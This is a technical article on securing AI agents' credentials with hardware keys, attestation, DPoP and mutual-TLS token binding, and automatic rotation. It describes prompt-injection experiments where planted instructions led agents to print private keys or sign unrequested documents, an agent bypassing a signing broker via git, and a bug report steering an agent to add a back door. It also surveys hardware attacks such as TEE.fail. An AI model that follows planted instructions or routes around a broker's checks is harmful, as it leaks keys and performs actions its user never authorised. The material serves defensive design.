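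4. The TPM signs both with an attestation key. The chip uses this key only on statements that it has put together itself, so malware cannot write a false quote and have the chip sign it.

5. The verifier checks that the attestation key belongs to a real TPM. Each chip has an endorsement key, for which its manufacturer issues a certificate. As *ESAU* explains, an outside certificate authority can confirm the link between the two keys, which spares the owner from showing the chip's permanent identity to every service.

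6. The verifier checks the signatures, the nonce and the attributes, and compares the register values with a list of software that it accepts. If everything is in order, the service stores the public key. From then on an ordinary signature from that key is enough.

On an AMD server, a confidential virtual machine requests a report from a separate security processor inside the main chip. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that the report contains a measurement of the virtual machine's initial memory and the version of AMD's firmware. The security processor signs the report with a key specific to that chip, and a chain of certificates connects the key to AMD. The virtual machine can supply a hash of its own public key to include in the report, which ties that key to the measured software.

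Both kinds of evidence describe how a system started. An agent's sandbox may start from an approved image and install forty packages in the next ten minutes, and the report will still match that image. Measurements also don't cover what the agent reads, so attestation can't distinguish an agent that follows a planted instruction from one that doesn't.

### How quickly a chip can sign

Sambrook and Sovio, at Huawei, connected a hardware key store to MCP and measured its performance. Their chip, an Infineon SLB9670, is a common type of separate TPM. It took about 341 milliseconds to produce one signature with a 2,048-bit RSA key, with little variation over 20 trials. A software imitation of an HSM took about one millisecond. The first signature after a pause was slower on both, at about 1,343 milliseconds for the TPM and 44 for the imitation.

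They then had several agents request signatures at once.

| Agents at once | Average wait, TPM | Signatures per second, TPM | Failed calls, TPM | Average wait, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 s | 0.44 | 0 of 5 | 0.05 s |
| 5 | 6.0 s | 0.47 | 0 of 25 | 0.06 s |
| 10 | 10.9 s | 0.20 | 1 of 50 | 0.08 s |
| 20 | 31.1 s | 0.27 | 67 of 100 | 0.17 s |

The wait for a single agent is nearly four times the 341 milliseconds of the first test. It is close to the time for a first signature, so the load test probably opened a new session on each call. The failures with 20 agents came from expired permissions, not chip errors. Each agent had permission to sign for 300 seconds, and a single signature took up to 179 seconds, so many agents ran out of time.

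The TPM runs one command at a time and cannot accept a batch, according to Google's guide. This makes queues hard to avoid. The operating system may also need the chip for its own operations, so a runaway agent could delay those too.

If the example agent makes 60 requests a minute and each needs its own signature, signing at 341 milliseconds per request would occupy the chip for about 20 seconds of every minute, which is tolerable. At the rate in the load test, the chip would produce about 26 signatures a minute, and the agent would fall steadily behind. Ten such agents on one machine would share about 12 signatures a minute.

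Sambrook and Sovio conclude that their system suits infrequent, valuable operations such as signing a commit, and that signing every web request would require a key outside the hardware. An alternative is to keep the key in hardware and sign less often. An SSH login needs one signature per connection, however many commands follow. For web services, the chip can sign once to obtain a short-lived token, though an ordinary bearer token can itself be copied.

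These figures come from one chip and one type of key. Elliptic-curve signatures, which most newer systems use, are usually faster on a TPM than RSA ones. Data-centre HSMs handle far more signatures. An enclave signs at roughly the speed of ordinary software because it uses the main processor.

### Which process asked for the signature

A command sent to a TPM includes a handle and perhaps a password, but nothing that identifies the program that sent it. The operating system decides which accounts may send commands to the chip, and any program running in one of those accounts can usually do so. Ganesan lists this among the limits of his own design, noting that most desktop operating systems cannot attest which process requested a signature. A password on the key adds little protection because the broker must store it, and malware in the same account can probably read it.

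In control experiments, Sambrook and Sovio gave agents ordinary document-signing tasks and planted instructions in what the agents read. Some instructions told the agent to print a private key. This succeeded in 8 of 36 trials when the key was in a file, but never when it was in the hardware store, because there was no file to print. Other instructions told the agent to sign a document that the user had not asked for. Agents using the hardware store with all further checks switched off signed the wrong document in 18 of 108 trials. Keeping the key in hardware did not prevent this, because the agent was allowed to request signatures.

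The rates mean little outside the experiment, because the team told the models to follow every instruction they encountered and left out a fourth model that had almost always refused. The comparison still isolates the hardware's effect.

In the same paper, Sambrook and Sovio warn that an operator may put a broker in front of a key to check each request, then let the standard SSH and git programs use the key directly for convenience. An agent that can run shell commands will then get its signature from git, bypassing the broker's checks. They therefore insist on separate keys for the developer's own tools and for the agent, and on keeping the configuration that allows direct use off any machine the agent can reach.

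There are several ways to narrow down who can ask.

| Arrangement | Who can no longer ask | Who still can |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account for the agent | Programs in the developer's account | Everything the agent runs; an administrator |
| Process-lineage check | Programs that the broker did not launch, directly or indirectly | Everything the agent runs; an administrator |
| Virtual machine with its own channel to the broker | Other programs on the host | Everything in the virtual machine; the host's administrator |
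| Enclave or confidential virtual machine | The host's administrator as well | Everything inside, and anyone who breaks the enclave hardware |

A separate account is the easiest option, because every operating system already enforces the boundary between users. The broker also needs its own account, or the agent could interfere with it.

Ganesan's local design adds a lineage check. The broker signs only for processes it started and their descendants, and it also checks the program's code signature where the operating system offers one. Ganesan accepts that an administrator can defeat this and that ancestry is hard to establish on some systems. The lineage check also doesn't stop a malicious package that the agent installs, because the package's script is a descendant of the agent. It blocks malware that arrives in other ways, but package installation is one of the most common routes. On some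 systems, a program can also take control of another program in the same account and make requests from a process with the right ancestry.

With a virtual machine, the broker accepts requests over a connection that only that machine has. Any request on it must come from inside the machine, so the broker doesn't need records of who started what. Ganesan suggests lightweight virtual machines with their own attestation as future work. For a developer's laptop, a virtual machine looks like the best of the four options, though it uses some extra memory and is somewhat less convenient. An enclave makes sense mainly when the operator doesn't trust whoever runs the host, as with a rented server.

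None of them can distinguish an honest process from the others the agent has started. An operator can therefore treat all of these processes as untrusted and limit what they can request. Ganesan's design creates a separate key for each agent at each service, so malware that gets the example agent's GitHub key to sign can't use that key at the cloud database.

### Failures that software could exploit

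An AI agent can call a device's interface, send it unusual requests and time the answers, but it cannot open the case or attach a probe. The most relevant flaws are therefore those that software can exploit, and the oldest of these were in the devices' interfaces.

Clulow (2003) found that a program could obtain keys marked as sensitive under PKCS#11 by combining calls that the standard permitted. The chips resisted tampering, but they offered so many functions for managing keys that some combinations revealed a key. *Formal Analysis of Key Integrity in PKCS#11* (Falcone and Focardi, 2010) considers a different attack, in which an attacker overwrites a stored key and honest users then use the replacement.

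Bortolozzo, Centenaro, Focardi and colleagues (2010), in *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens*, measured how common the problem was. Their program, Tookan, identified the functions a device offered, searched a model of the device for a sequence of calls that would expose a key, and tried that sequence on the device. It extracted keys from nine of 17 commercial tokens. The other eight had severely restricted functions, so none of the 17 was both fully functional and safe. The Ca' Foscari Security Group's announcement of the results, also titled *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (2010), named Aladdin, Gemalto, RSA and Siemens among the makers. Some devices could be attacked without a clever sequence of calls. The group's project page lists tokens that let a program read "unextractable" keys directly, which the standard forbids, and others that let it remove the "unextractable"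 marking.

The team also published a secure configuration that required no new cryptography and showed it working in a simulated token. These results are 16 years old and do not show how current products behave, but they are a reason to keep the full interface away from an agent. Sambrook and Sovio's agent can list keys and request signatures, while only the operator's own program can set up a session or approve a request.

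A chip can also generate a weak key. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a code library that Infineon supplied for its security chips. The library generated RSA keys with a regular structure, which made it feasible to calculate the private key from the public one. An attacker needed only the public key, which is meant to be shared, and no access to the chip. The flaw affected TPMs in many laptops and roughly three-quarters of a million Estonian identity cards, whose certificates Estonia suspended. Firmware updates corrected the generator, but the keys it had already made remained weak.

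TPM-FAIL, an attack published in 2020, exploited the time that some TPMs take to sign. That time depended slightly on secret values, so an attacker who used ordinary software to time enough signatures could work out the private key. Werling and colleagues report that the flaw affected Intel's firmware TPMs, which run inside the processor or chipset, and separate chips from STMicroelectronics. Both companies issued firmware updates.

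Other attacks leave the key in the chip but defeat the policy that ties its use to the measured software. Werling and colleagues cite work from 2018 that used power management to reset a TPM's registers and forge their contents, and research from 2024 that reset separate TPM chips using only software. An attacker could then imitate an approved boot. The damage depends on what the policy protects. With BitLocker, the TPM releases a disk key to any software that satisfies the policy, so the attacker obtains the key. A signing key under the same policy would stay in the chip, and the attacker could use it only on that machine.

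The most serious software attack of 2026 affects cloud servers. AMD had designed SEV-SNP, its current system for confidential virtual machines, so that flaws in old firmware would not undermine new versions. Each firmware version signs attestation reports with its own key, which the chip derives by hashing a root secret a certain number of times, with fewer rounds for newer versions. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so code that takes over old firmware cannot calculate a newer version's key, provided the root secret stays hidden.

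Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with this system. They ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021. They could then recover the secret because AMD had protected the fuses that store it against reading but not properly against writing. Anyone with the secret can forge a valid report for any firmware version and use it to get keys from a service that releases them only to attested enclaves.

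The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware. A dishonest employee of a cloud company or an intruder with the same rights might have that access, but an agent inside a rented virtual machine does not. When Shen and Qin reported the second half of the attack in April 2026, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on a vulnerability already disclosed. It does depend on that older flaw, but the flaw is in boot code that is part of the silicon and can't be updated.

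### Attacks that need the machine itself

Physical attacks matter when a machine is stolen or is in a building that its user does not control. Werling and colleagues reset the TPMs of a Lenovo laptop and a desktop PC while both computers were running, then replayed the measurements of a normal Windows boot. The TPMs released the disk keys after less than ten minutes of physical access. A researcher discovered the method in 2004 on an earlier generation of TPM. Both computers had an Infineon SLB9670, the model that Sambrook and Sovio used for their signing tests.

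Werling and colleagues recommend requiring a PIN or password in addition to the measurements, and using TPMs inside the processor for new designs. If a server restarts at night with nobody there to enter the PIN, the operator has to accept that the agent stays offline until morning. TPMs inside the processor have no exposed wiring to attack, but other researchers have broken AMD's version by disturbing its power supply, and a PIN did not help against that attack.

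EUCLEAK, from 2024, was another leak during signing, this time through electromagnetic emissions. It affected Infineon security chips in several products, including older YubiKeys, which are USB keys for logging in. An attacker who had the device and laboratory equipment could recover an elliptic-curve private key.

The 2025 attacks on server enclaves had wider consequences. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a device between a server's memory and its processor to observe the encrypted data passing between them. They built the device from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

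Researchers extracted the key that authenticates a machine's attestations from fully updated Intel servers, which let them produce valid attestations for software that was running unprotected. They also presented another computer's attestation for an Nvidia graphics processor as their own. They took signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest servers. A broker that signs in a cloud enclave could lose its private key in the same way. All the servers in Secret, a blockchain network, shared one master key, so an attack on a single server exposed the whole network's data.

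*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and a related attack, Battering RAM, to the same cause. Server processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, which lets an observer recognize repeated values. An earlier Intel design for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up that design to increase the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

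No update can fix the flaw, since the encryption is built into the processor. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of Xeon servers as affected and repeats that the product does not promise to resist such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no fix. *TEE Anchor* considers waiting for better hardware unrealistic as of 2026.

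Some services have instead begun to check where a server is, accepting evidence only from machines in known data centres or from a list of individual processors. This is sensible, but it means an enclave offers less than intended. Customers still have to trust anyone with physical access to the server, although they no longer have to trust the cloud company's administrators.

### Why a flawed key is slow to replace

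If someone steals the example agent's database password, the issuer can create another in seconds and the broker can use it immediately. Replacing a hardware key takes longer because the owner first needs sound hardware on which to make a new one. Firmware updates were enough to fix TPM-FAIL and most cases of ROCA. YubiKeys do not accept firmware updates, so owners who wanted to eliminate EUCLEAK had to replace the devices. Memory encryption in affected servers will also stay vulnerable until their owners replace the servers.

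Every service that stored the old public key, such as GitHub or the cloud platform, must then register the new one and delete the old one, and there may be no central list of those services. A service that requires attestation will also check the new key's attestation. In Ganesan's design, a person has also signed a statement of what the agent may do. That statement identifies the key by its fingerprint, so the same person has to sign a new statement when the key changes.

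Services have trouble identifying the weak keys. A flawed chip still has a genuine certificate from its manufacturer, so the verifier needs another source to identify which models and firmware versions to refuse. For EPYC Milan, even the version number is unreliable, because an attacker with the root secret can forge a report that appears to come from fully updated firmware. A cautious verifier would have to reject the whole generation, including servers that nobody has attacked.

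Nobody can copy a non-exportable key, so its owner has no backup. If the chip fails or the owner must suddenly stop using it, the agent loses access until someone enrols a replacement. Operators can register a second key in advance, preferably in hardware from a different manufacturer, because two keys from the same product line could fail at the same time. The ROCA and EUCLEAK vulnerabilities both affected Infineon chips.

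## Tying each token to the hardware key

Chips sign slowly, so a broker often uses its hardware key once, to log in, and then sends a token with each request. If the token is a bearer token, the hardware protects only the login, because a copy of the token works without the chip.

People who use websites have the same problem. Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials making stolen cookies useless* points out that whether someone logs in with a password, a code or a passkey, the site then sends the browser a session cookie, which is also a bearer token. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* explains that stolen cookies keep working even after antivirus software removes the malware that took them.

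The remedy is a key-bound token, in which the issuer records the key that the token is tied to. OAuth has two standard ways for a sender to prove that it can use that key. With mutual TLS, the sender proves this when it opens a connection, and with DPoP, it does so with every request.

### Certificate-bound tokens

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. Normally only the server presents a certificate, a file that contains its public key. In mutual TLS the client presents one too, and signs part of the opening exchange, or handshake, to prove that it has the matching private key.

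Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, turn that proof into a check on tokens. Their standard, known as RFC 8705, works like this:

1. The broker opens a mutual TLS connection to the issuer and asks for a token.

2. The issuer computes a SHA-256 hash of the broker's certificate and writes it into the token.

3. The broker connects to the service with the same certificate and sends the token.

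4. The service hashes the certificate from this connection and compares the result with the hash in the token. If they differ, it rejects the request as having an invalid token.

A thief with a copied token can connect with a different certificate, but that certificate's hash won't match the one tied to the token. Copying the broker's certificate doesn't help either, because the handshake needs a signature made with the matching private key.

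The service only compares hashes, so it doesn't need to check who issued the certificate, and a broker can make its own. The chip signs once per connection, so even a slow TPM can keep up if the broker leaves its connections open.

The token arrives after the handshake, so a service must decide before seeing the token whether to request a certificate. Campbell and colleagues expect many services to put mutual TLS on a separate address as a result. They also warn that browsers tend to respond to a certificate request with an intrusive window asking the user to choose a certificate. Replacing the broker's certificate invalidates every token tied to the old one, so the broker has to request new tokens at the same time.

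Large services usually decrypt TLS traffic at a load balancer, a proxy that distributes requests among several servers. The load balancer receives the client's certificate and must pass its details to the application, but RFC 8705 does not specify how. If the load balancer uses a request header, it must delete any such header that the client sent. Otherwise a thief could send a header containing the details of the broker's certificate, which is not secret.

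If the agent works through an injecting proxy, the service sees only the proxy's handshake, so the proxy must hold the certificate's private key.

### One DPoP request

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), also known as RFC 9449, defines the proof of possession as a small signed document that the client sends in a request header next to the token.

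Suppose GitHub issued DPoP tokens and the example agent wanted to open a pull request. The broker asks the issuer for a token and includes a proof signed with the broker's private key. The issuer hashes the broker's public key and writes the result, called a thumbprint, into the token. To open the pull request, the broker sends the token with a new proof. The table shows the fields that matter. The thumbprint, identifier and token hash are shortened from the standard's examples.

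| Field | Where it is | Example value | What the service checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| jkt | Token | 0ZcO…uA4I, the thumbprint of the broker's public key | It matches the public key in the proof |
| jwk | Proof | The broker's public key | It verifies the proof's signature |
| htm | Proof | POST | It is the method of this request |
| htu | Proof | api.github.com/repos/acme/shop/pulls | It is the address of this request, ignoring any query after a question mark |
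| iat | Proof | 1791367330, or 10:02:10 UTC on 7 October 2026 | It is recent, usually within seconds or minutes |
| jti | Proof | e1j3…LAEB, a random identifier | It has not appeared before, if the service keeps a record |
| ath | Proof | fUHy…mQEo, a hash of the token | It matches the token in this request |

Two equations tie the three parts together, where H is SHA-256:

H(public key in the proof) = jkt

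H(token) = ath

If a malicious package copies the token and sends it to a thief's laptop, the thief can write a new proof with the right method and address, the current time and a fresh identifier. The thief can also compute the token hash from the stolen token. The signature is valid because the thief signs with their own key and puts the matching public key in the proof. But the first equation fails because the hash of that public key doesn't match the thumbprint in the token. The service refuses the request, and the error message in the standard's example is "Invalid DPoP key binding".

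If the thief puts the broker's public key in the proof instead, the thumbprint matches but the signature fails. A thief who steals a finished proof along with the token can use it only for one method and address, and only while its timestamp is recent. A service that records proof identifiers will also reject a second use, though Fett and colleagues note that this check isn't always feasible when several servers answer at one address without sharing their records.

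DPoP also protects a token meant for GitHub if a hostile server receives it. The server's operator can't use the token at GitHub because they can't produce the matching proofs. An issuer could get a similar result by naming the intended service in each token, but Fett and colleagues say many organisations have found this too cumbersome.

Each request needs its own signature, and preferably each retry does too. A TPM as slow as the one Sambrook and Sovio timed would slow down a busy agent, so mutual TLS or a faster key store would suit that agent better.

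### Device Bound Session Credentials

Browsers have recently begun to use a looser binding that needs far fewer signatures. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) keep ordinary cookies but make them expire within minutes unless the browser renews them with a key held on the device. Helme describes the exchange:

1. After a login, the site's reply offers registration and includes a challenge.

2. The browser creates a key pair for this session, signs the challenge and returns the signature with the public key. Chrome keeps the private key in the TPM on Windows and in the Secure Enclave on a Mac.

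3. The site stores the public key and issues an extra cookie, which lasts 300 seconds in Helme's example. Later requests must include it.

4. Shortly before the cookie expires, the browser signs another challenge. The site checks the signature against the stored public key and issues the next cookie.

Between renewals the cookie is still a bearer token, so a thief can use a fresh copy for up to five minutes. After that the thief needs a signature from the victim's device. The same limit would apply to a developer who copied cookies from a browser into a sandbox so that an agent could use a website.

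*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains that each session gets a separate key and the browser sends the site no attestation, so that sites cannot use the keys to track people. Without attestation, a site has to trust the browser about where the key is stored. Google is considering software keys for devices that lack suitable hardware. It is also working on ways to tie a session to a key the site already trusts, which could help if malware is on the machine at login.

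Google announced Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in April 2024, after earlier attempts at the same idea, Channel ID and Token Binding, were not widely adopted. The Windows version was released to the public in early 2026, in Chrome 145 according to Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, and in Chrome 146 according to Ackerman and colleagues. On 28 May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that DBSC was generally available for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows. It is on by default for Workspace customers, whose administrators cannot turn it off.

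Support elsewhere is patchy. Clubic's *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session*, a French news report, says that Chrome on macOS has had the feature since version 147 but that Google is enabling it in stages. Microsoft has run a trial in Edge. According to Clubic, neither Edge nor any other browser built on Chrome's code has a published timetable. Browsers without support continue to use ordinary cookies without warning the user.

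Some machines also lack the hardware. About 60% of Windows Chrome installations had a TPM when Google opened its beta for Workspace, according to Feisty Duck's *Google debuts device bound session credentials against session hijacking*.

Report URI, a web security service, was one of the first sites outside Google to adopt DBSC. *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026) reports that the site has offered it at every login since 1 September and that 67.7% of active sessions now use it. This figure measures how many of the site's users have a suitable browser. Most of the site's users are developers and security professionals, so an ordinary site would probably see a lower share.

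There is less evidence that DBSC reduces theft. Ackerman and colleagues say that Google has seen "a significant reduction in session theft" among protected sessions, but they give no figure and do not explain the comparison. People with recent browsers and TPMs may already have had less malware, and thieves may have moved on to unprotected sessions. Google's staged release on macOS has a control group, which could provide a fairer comparison, but Google does not seem to have published any results yet.

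### Who holds the proof key

With DBSC, the browser does the signing, and a web page's code never handles the key. Designers of agent systems disagree about whether to keep this separation.

Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, describes a pattern in which a broker gives each agent a token for one task, lasting five minutes by default. The token works only with "a private key the agent holds", so a token stolen in transit or from a log is useless on its own. But if the agent can read its key, the agent or a malicious package it installs can send both the key and the token to another machine.

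Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, favours keeping the key away from the agent. The first of five principles in Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* is that credentials should be short-lived and bound. A separate broker issues a credential that names the agent, the person it acts for and the task. The credential expires by the end of the task and works only with a proof key that the harness holds and the model never receives. The paper suggests DPoP for the binding but does not require it. It describes a reference architecture and reports no tests of it.

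A possible compromise between the two designs is to put the agent's key in a chip, so that the agent can request signatures but not read the key. However, Fett and colleagues point out that an intruder who can use a non-exportable key can make proofs on the victim's device and send requests with them from another device. Each proof is valid for only one method and address, but the intruder can keep requesting more.

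| Where the proof key is | What the agent can send to another machine and use there |
|---|---|
| In a file or in memory that the agent can read | The token and the key |
| In a chip that the agent can ask for signatures | The token and a supply of finished proofs |
| With the harness, which sends the signed requests itself | Nothing, as long as neither the key nor any proof enters the sandbox |

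Only the last arrangement, in which the harness holds the key, keeps the agent from copying the credential, and only if the harness limits how the key is used. If the harness offers a tool that returns a signed proof for any address the agent names, the agent can do as much as if it had direct use of the chip. The harness should instead accept a description of the action, build the request, sign it and return only the service's reply. Artis does not say whether "the agent" includes the program around the model, so a developer could follow its pattern and put the key in the harness.

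The harness must also keep whatever it uses to obtain tokens out of the agent's reach. Fett and colleagues describe an attack in which malicious code in a web page uses the victim's existing session to quietly start a new login and request a token tied to the attacker's own key. The attacker can then use that token on their own machine, even when the victim's is offline. An agent that controls a signed-in browser might be able to do the same.

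### Proofs made in advance

The client sets the timestamp in a DPoP proof, so an intruder who can use the key can make proofs dated next week. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who generates a supply of proofs on a bank computer and takes them elsewhere. The service would then verify only that the sender has a proof, which is weaker than verifying that the sender has the key.

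Proofs made in advance become useless when the current token expires, because each proof must include the token's hash and nobody can compute the hash of a token that doesn't exist yet. A service can limit the damage further by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable nonce that the service chooses. Proofs containing an old nonce then fail once the service stops accepting it. If a request arrives without the nonce, the service rejects the request and sends a nonce, and the client retries with a new proof that includes it. The service can send the next nonce in any successful reply, which avoids a rejected request each time the nonce changes.

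Fett and colleagues make nonces optional and advise services that don't use them to keep tokens short-lived. Nonces can't stop an intruder who is still on the machine, because the intruder can have each new nonce signed as it arrives.

### What the signature leaves out

A DPoP proof covers a request's HTTP method and the main part of its address, but not the query string, the other headers or the body. Fett and colleagues deliberately limited what it covers because software along the route may make harmless changes to a request, and these would break a signature over the whole request.

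The same proof would therefore be valid for the pull request whatever its title, description or source branch. The risk could be greater with a database. If the example agent's cloud database accepted queries over the web, all sent by POST to one address with the query in the body, a proof made for reading one customer's error log would also be valid for a query that read the whole customer table.

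TLS protects the request body in transit, but not inside a proxy that decrypts it. A DPoP proof still works through such a proxy because it is an ordinary header, but the proxy could attach it to a different body. In Silverlock's design, the harness therefore fixes the complete request, including every argument that affects what the request can reach, before checking it against policy. The harness must then send exactly the request it checked. The DPoP standard also allows extra fields in the proof, so a service could require a hash of the body if both it and the harness supported this.

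### Services that accept only bearer tokens

Many services cannot check a proof. Fett and colleagues expect that a service unaware of DPoP would ignore the thumbprint and accept a key-bound token as an ordinary bearer token. They see this as a benefit because an organisation can upgrade its services one at a time. However, a thief can use a stolen token at any service that hasn't been upgraded. Services that support both bearer and key-bound tokens must reject a key-bound token sent without a proof, or a thief could use it as a bearer token by leaving the proof out.

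An issuer can also return a bearer token when the client asked for a bound one. With DPoP, the reply states the token's type, and Fett and colleagues tell clients that need the protection to discard the reply if the type isn't DPoP. Similarly, under RFC 8705, if a client that normally uses mutual TLS connects without it, the issuer may either refuse the request or issue an unbound token. A broker that doesn't check could go on for months using tokens that work for anyone who copies them.

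GitHub's personal access tokens support neither binding, so the broker has to keep the token itself out of the sandbox. DPoP cannot protect a Postgres login because Postgres doesn't use HTTP headers. Postgres can check a client's certificate over mutual TLS, though, and a broker could use a hardware key for that connection.

### A valid proof of an unwanted action

Suppose a stranger writes a bug report that tricks the example agent into opening a pull request that adds a back door. The agent passes the action to the harness, which signs it with the right key and a fresh nonce. The thumbprint, the signature and the token hash all match. GitHub accepts the request, which is correct under the standard, because the proof shows only that the broker's key was used for this request.

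The proof doesn't include what the user asked for. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) also distinguish authentication, which establishes who sent a request, from authorisation, which decides whether that sender may perform this action for this person. They note that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. The harness could have refused to sign the pull request only if someone had given it a rule that the back door violated.

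## Short lifetimes and automatic rotation

If a service accepts only bearer tokens, the issuer can still limit how long a stolen copy works by giving each token a short lifetime. A program must then keep fetching replacements without a person's help and without interrupting the agent.

Rotation replaces a credential and invalidates the old one. A thief can keep using a stolen credential until it is invalidated, even if a replacement has been issued. But invalidating the old credential as soon as its replacement appears would break any request still using it, so most automatic systems keep both valid for a while.

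### Workload certificates

SPIFFE is an open standard for giving identities to running programs, and SPIRE is its reference software. A SPIFFE identity looks like a web address, such as spiffe://acme.example/bugfix-broker. A program usually proves it with a certificate, which SPIRE makes valid for one hour by default. The cycle runs as follows for a broker:

1. Each machine runs a SPIRE helper program. (SPIRE calls it an agent, but it contains no AI.) The helper proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with a TPM or a signed document from the cloud platform.

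2. The broker connects to the helper through a local socket and presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, then compares details such as the user account or container image with the server's list of registered programs.

3. If they match, the broker receives a certificate signed by the server, together with the private key that belongs to it.

4. About halfway through the certificate's life, the helper generates a new key pair, obtains a new certificate and sends both to the broker over the same connection.

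5. The broker uses the new certificate for new connections. The old one remains valid until it expires, roughly half an hour later. Connections that are already open usually continue, because TLS checks certificates only during the handshake.

SPIFFE relies on the old certificate expiring and has no step for revoking it. The SPIRE server also changes its signing key from time to time. It distributes the new public key to other programs before it starts signing with the matching private key, and withdraws the old public key only after the certificates signed with the old private key have expired.

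The broker keeps the private key in step 3 in ordinary memory, so this cycle protects the key less than a chip would. If the AI agent's sandbox could reach the socket and matched an entry on the list, the agent would receive a key that it could read and copy.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, compared nine standards and token formats with a list of security requirements for agents. By their reading of the specifications, only SPIFFE/SPIRE directly provides automatic rotation. They also found that three common frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, don't provide it by default. They give MCP partial credit for rotation in one table and no credit in another. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents' access.

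### Database accounts created on demand

Vault, a program from the company HashiCorp, can create a database account when a program asks for one and delete it afterwards. For the example agent's Postgres database, the cycle would be:

1. The broker logs in to Vault and asks for an account of a certain type, such as one that can only read error logs. An operator has already given Vault the database commands that create such an account.

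2. Vault runs the commands using its own administrator login. Postgres now has a new account with a random name and password.

3. Vault gives the broker the name and password with a lease, which states how long they will last and whether the broker can extend them.

4. Before the lease ends, the broker asks Vault to renew it. This extends the life of the same account, and the password stays the same.

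5. As the account approaches its maximum lifetime, the broker requests another and starts using it for new queries. Both accounts work until the first lease ends.

6. When a lease ends, or an operator revokes it early, Vault runs commands that delete the account. An open connection can survive this, so the operator should have the commands close the account's connections too.

Renewing a lease does not rotate the password, so a thief who has copied it also benefits from the extension. The maximum lifetime therefore limits how long a thief can use the password. If an operator sets a five-minute lease with a 24-hour maximum, a stolen password can work for up to 24 hours as long as the lease keeps being renewed.

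Vault can also keep one permanent account and change its password on a schedule. Lynch and Panchal note in *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets* that several sessions may then share the account, making it harder to trace a query to the person behind it. The old password also stops working as soon as it is replaced, so a program that has missed the change cannot log in. Queries are easier to trace when Vault creates accounts on demand, but agents can't get these accounts while Vault is down, and the database has to handle extra connections.

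In Lynch and Panchal's design, the model never receives the database password. An MCP server gets it from Vault, runs the query and returns the results. Vault's log includes the name of the user the agent was working for.

HashiCorp's *Rethinking infrastructure access in the age of agentic AI* goes further and describes accounts created for a single session. In its demonstration, an agent investigates a broken web server and looks up the affected customers in a Postgres database. Boundary, HashiCorp's access broker, gives the agent a separate account on each system. About 20 minutes later, after a person has approved the repair, the agent gets a new account to carry it out. By then, Boundary has removed the earlier one.

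A thief who intercepts a credential of this sort can use it until the session or lease ends, so HashiCorp's claim that it cannot cause damage because it expires after use is too strong. The database session in the demonstration lasted long enough to read four customers' records and support tickets.

### Temporary cloud tokens

Cloud platforms can accept an identity that another system has signed, an arrangement called identity federation. No one has to store a cloud password where the program runs. On Amazon's platform, the exchange works like this:

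1. The system that runs the broker, such as GitHub's build service, gives it a signed identity token. The token names the program and the service it is meant for.

2. The broker sends the token to Amazon's token service and asks for a particular role, or set of permissions.

3. The token service checks the signature and compares the token's contents with the role's trust rules, which specify who may use the role.

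4. If everything matches, the service returns temporary cloud credentials. They last an hour by default.

5. Shortly before they expire, the broker's cloud software repeats the exchange with a fresh identity token. The old credentials continue to work until their original expiry time.

An identity token that lasts five minutes can thus be exchanged for a cloud session that lasts an hour. The script in the GitHub attack that iXBT reported stole identity tokens for this purpose. To calculate how long a theft could do harm, operators should use the lifetime of the longest-lived credential the thief could obtain, which may not be the stolen one.

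| Cycle | What triggers renewal | What overlaps | What ends the old credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRE certificate | About half its lifetime has passed | Old and new certificates | Expiry |
| Vault database account | The lease, then the maximum lifetime, is close to ending | Old and new accounts | Vault deletes the account |
| Federated cloud credentials | Expiry is close | Old and new credentials | Expiry |

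### How long a stolen copy works

Suppose a token lasts T minutes and a thief copies it at a random moment in that time. Every remaining lifetime from zero to T is equally likely, so the chance that the copy still works d minutes later is:

P = 1 − d/T, for d less than T, and zero after that

Five minutes after it is copied, a 60-minute token has a 92% chance of still working, a 15-minute token has a 67% chance, and a five-minute token will have expired.

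Now suppose the owner detects the theft and revokes the token after D minutes. The copy stops working at expiry or revocation, whichever comes first. Averaged over all possible moments of theft, the exposure is:

D − D²/(2T) minutes, for D less than T

If detection takes longer than the token's whole life, revocation makes no difference and the average exposure is T/2.

| Token lifetime | Chance it works after 5 minutes | Average exposure if revoked after 2 minutes | After 10 minutes | After a day |
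|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 92% | 2.0 minutes | 9.2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 67% | 1.9 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 0% | 1.6 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| No expiry | 100% | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 24 hours |

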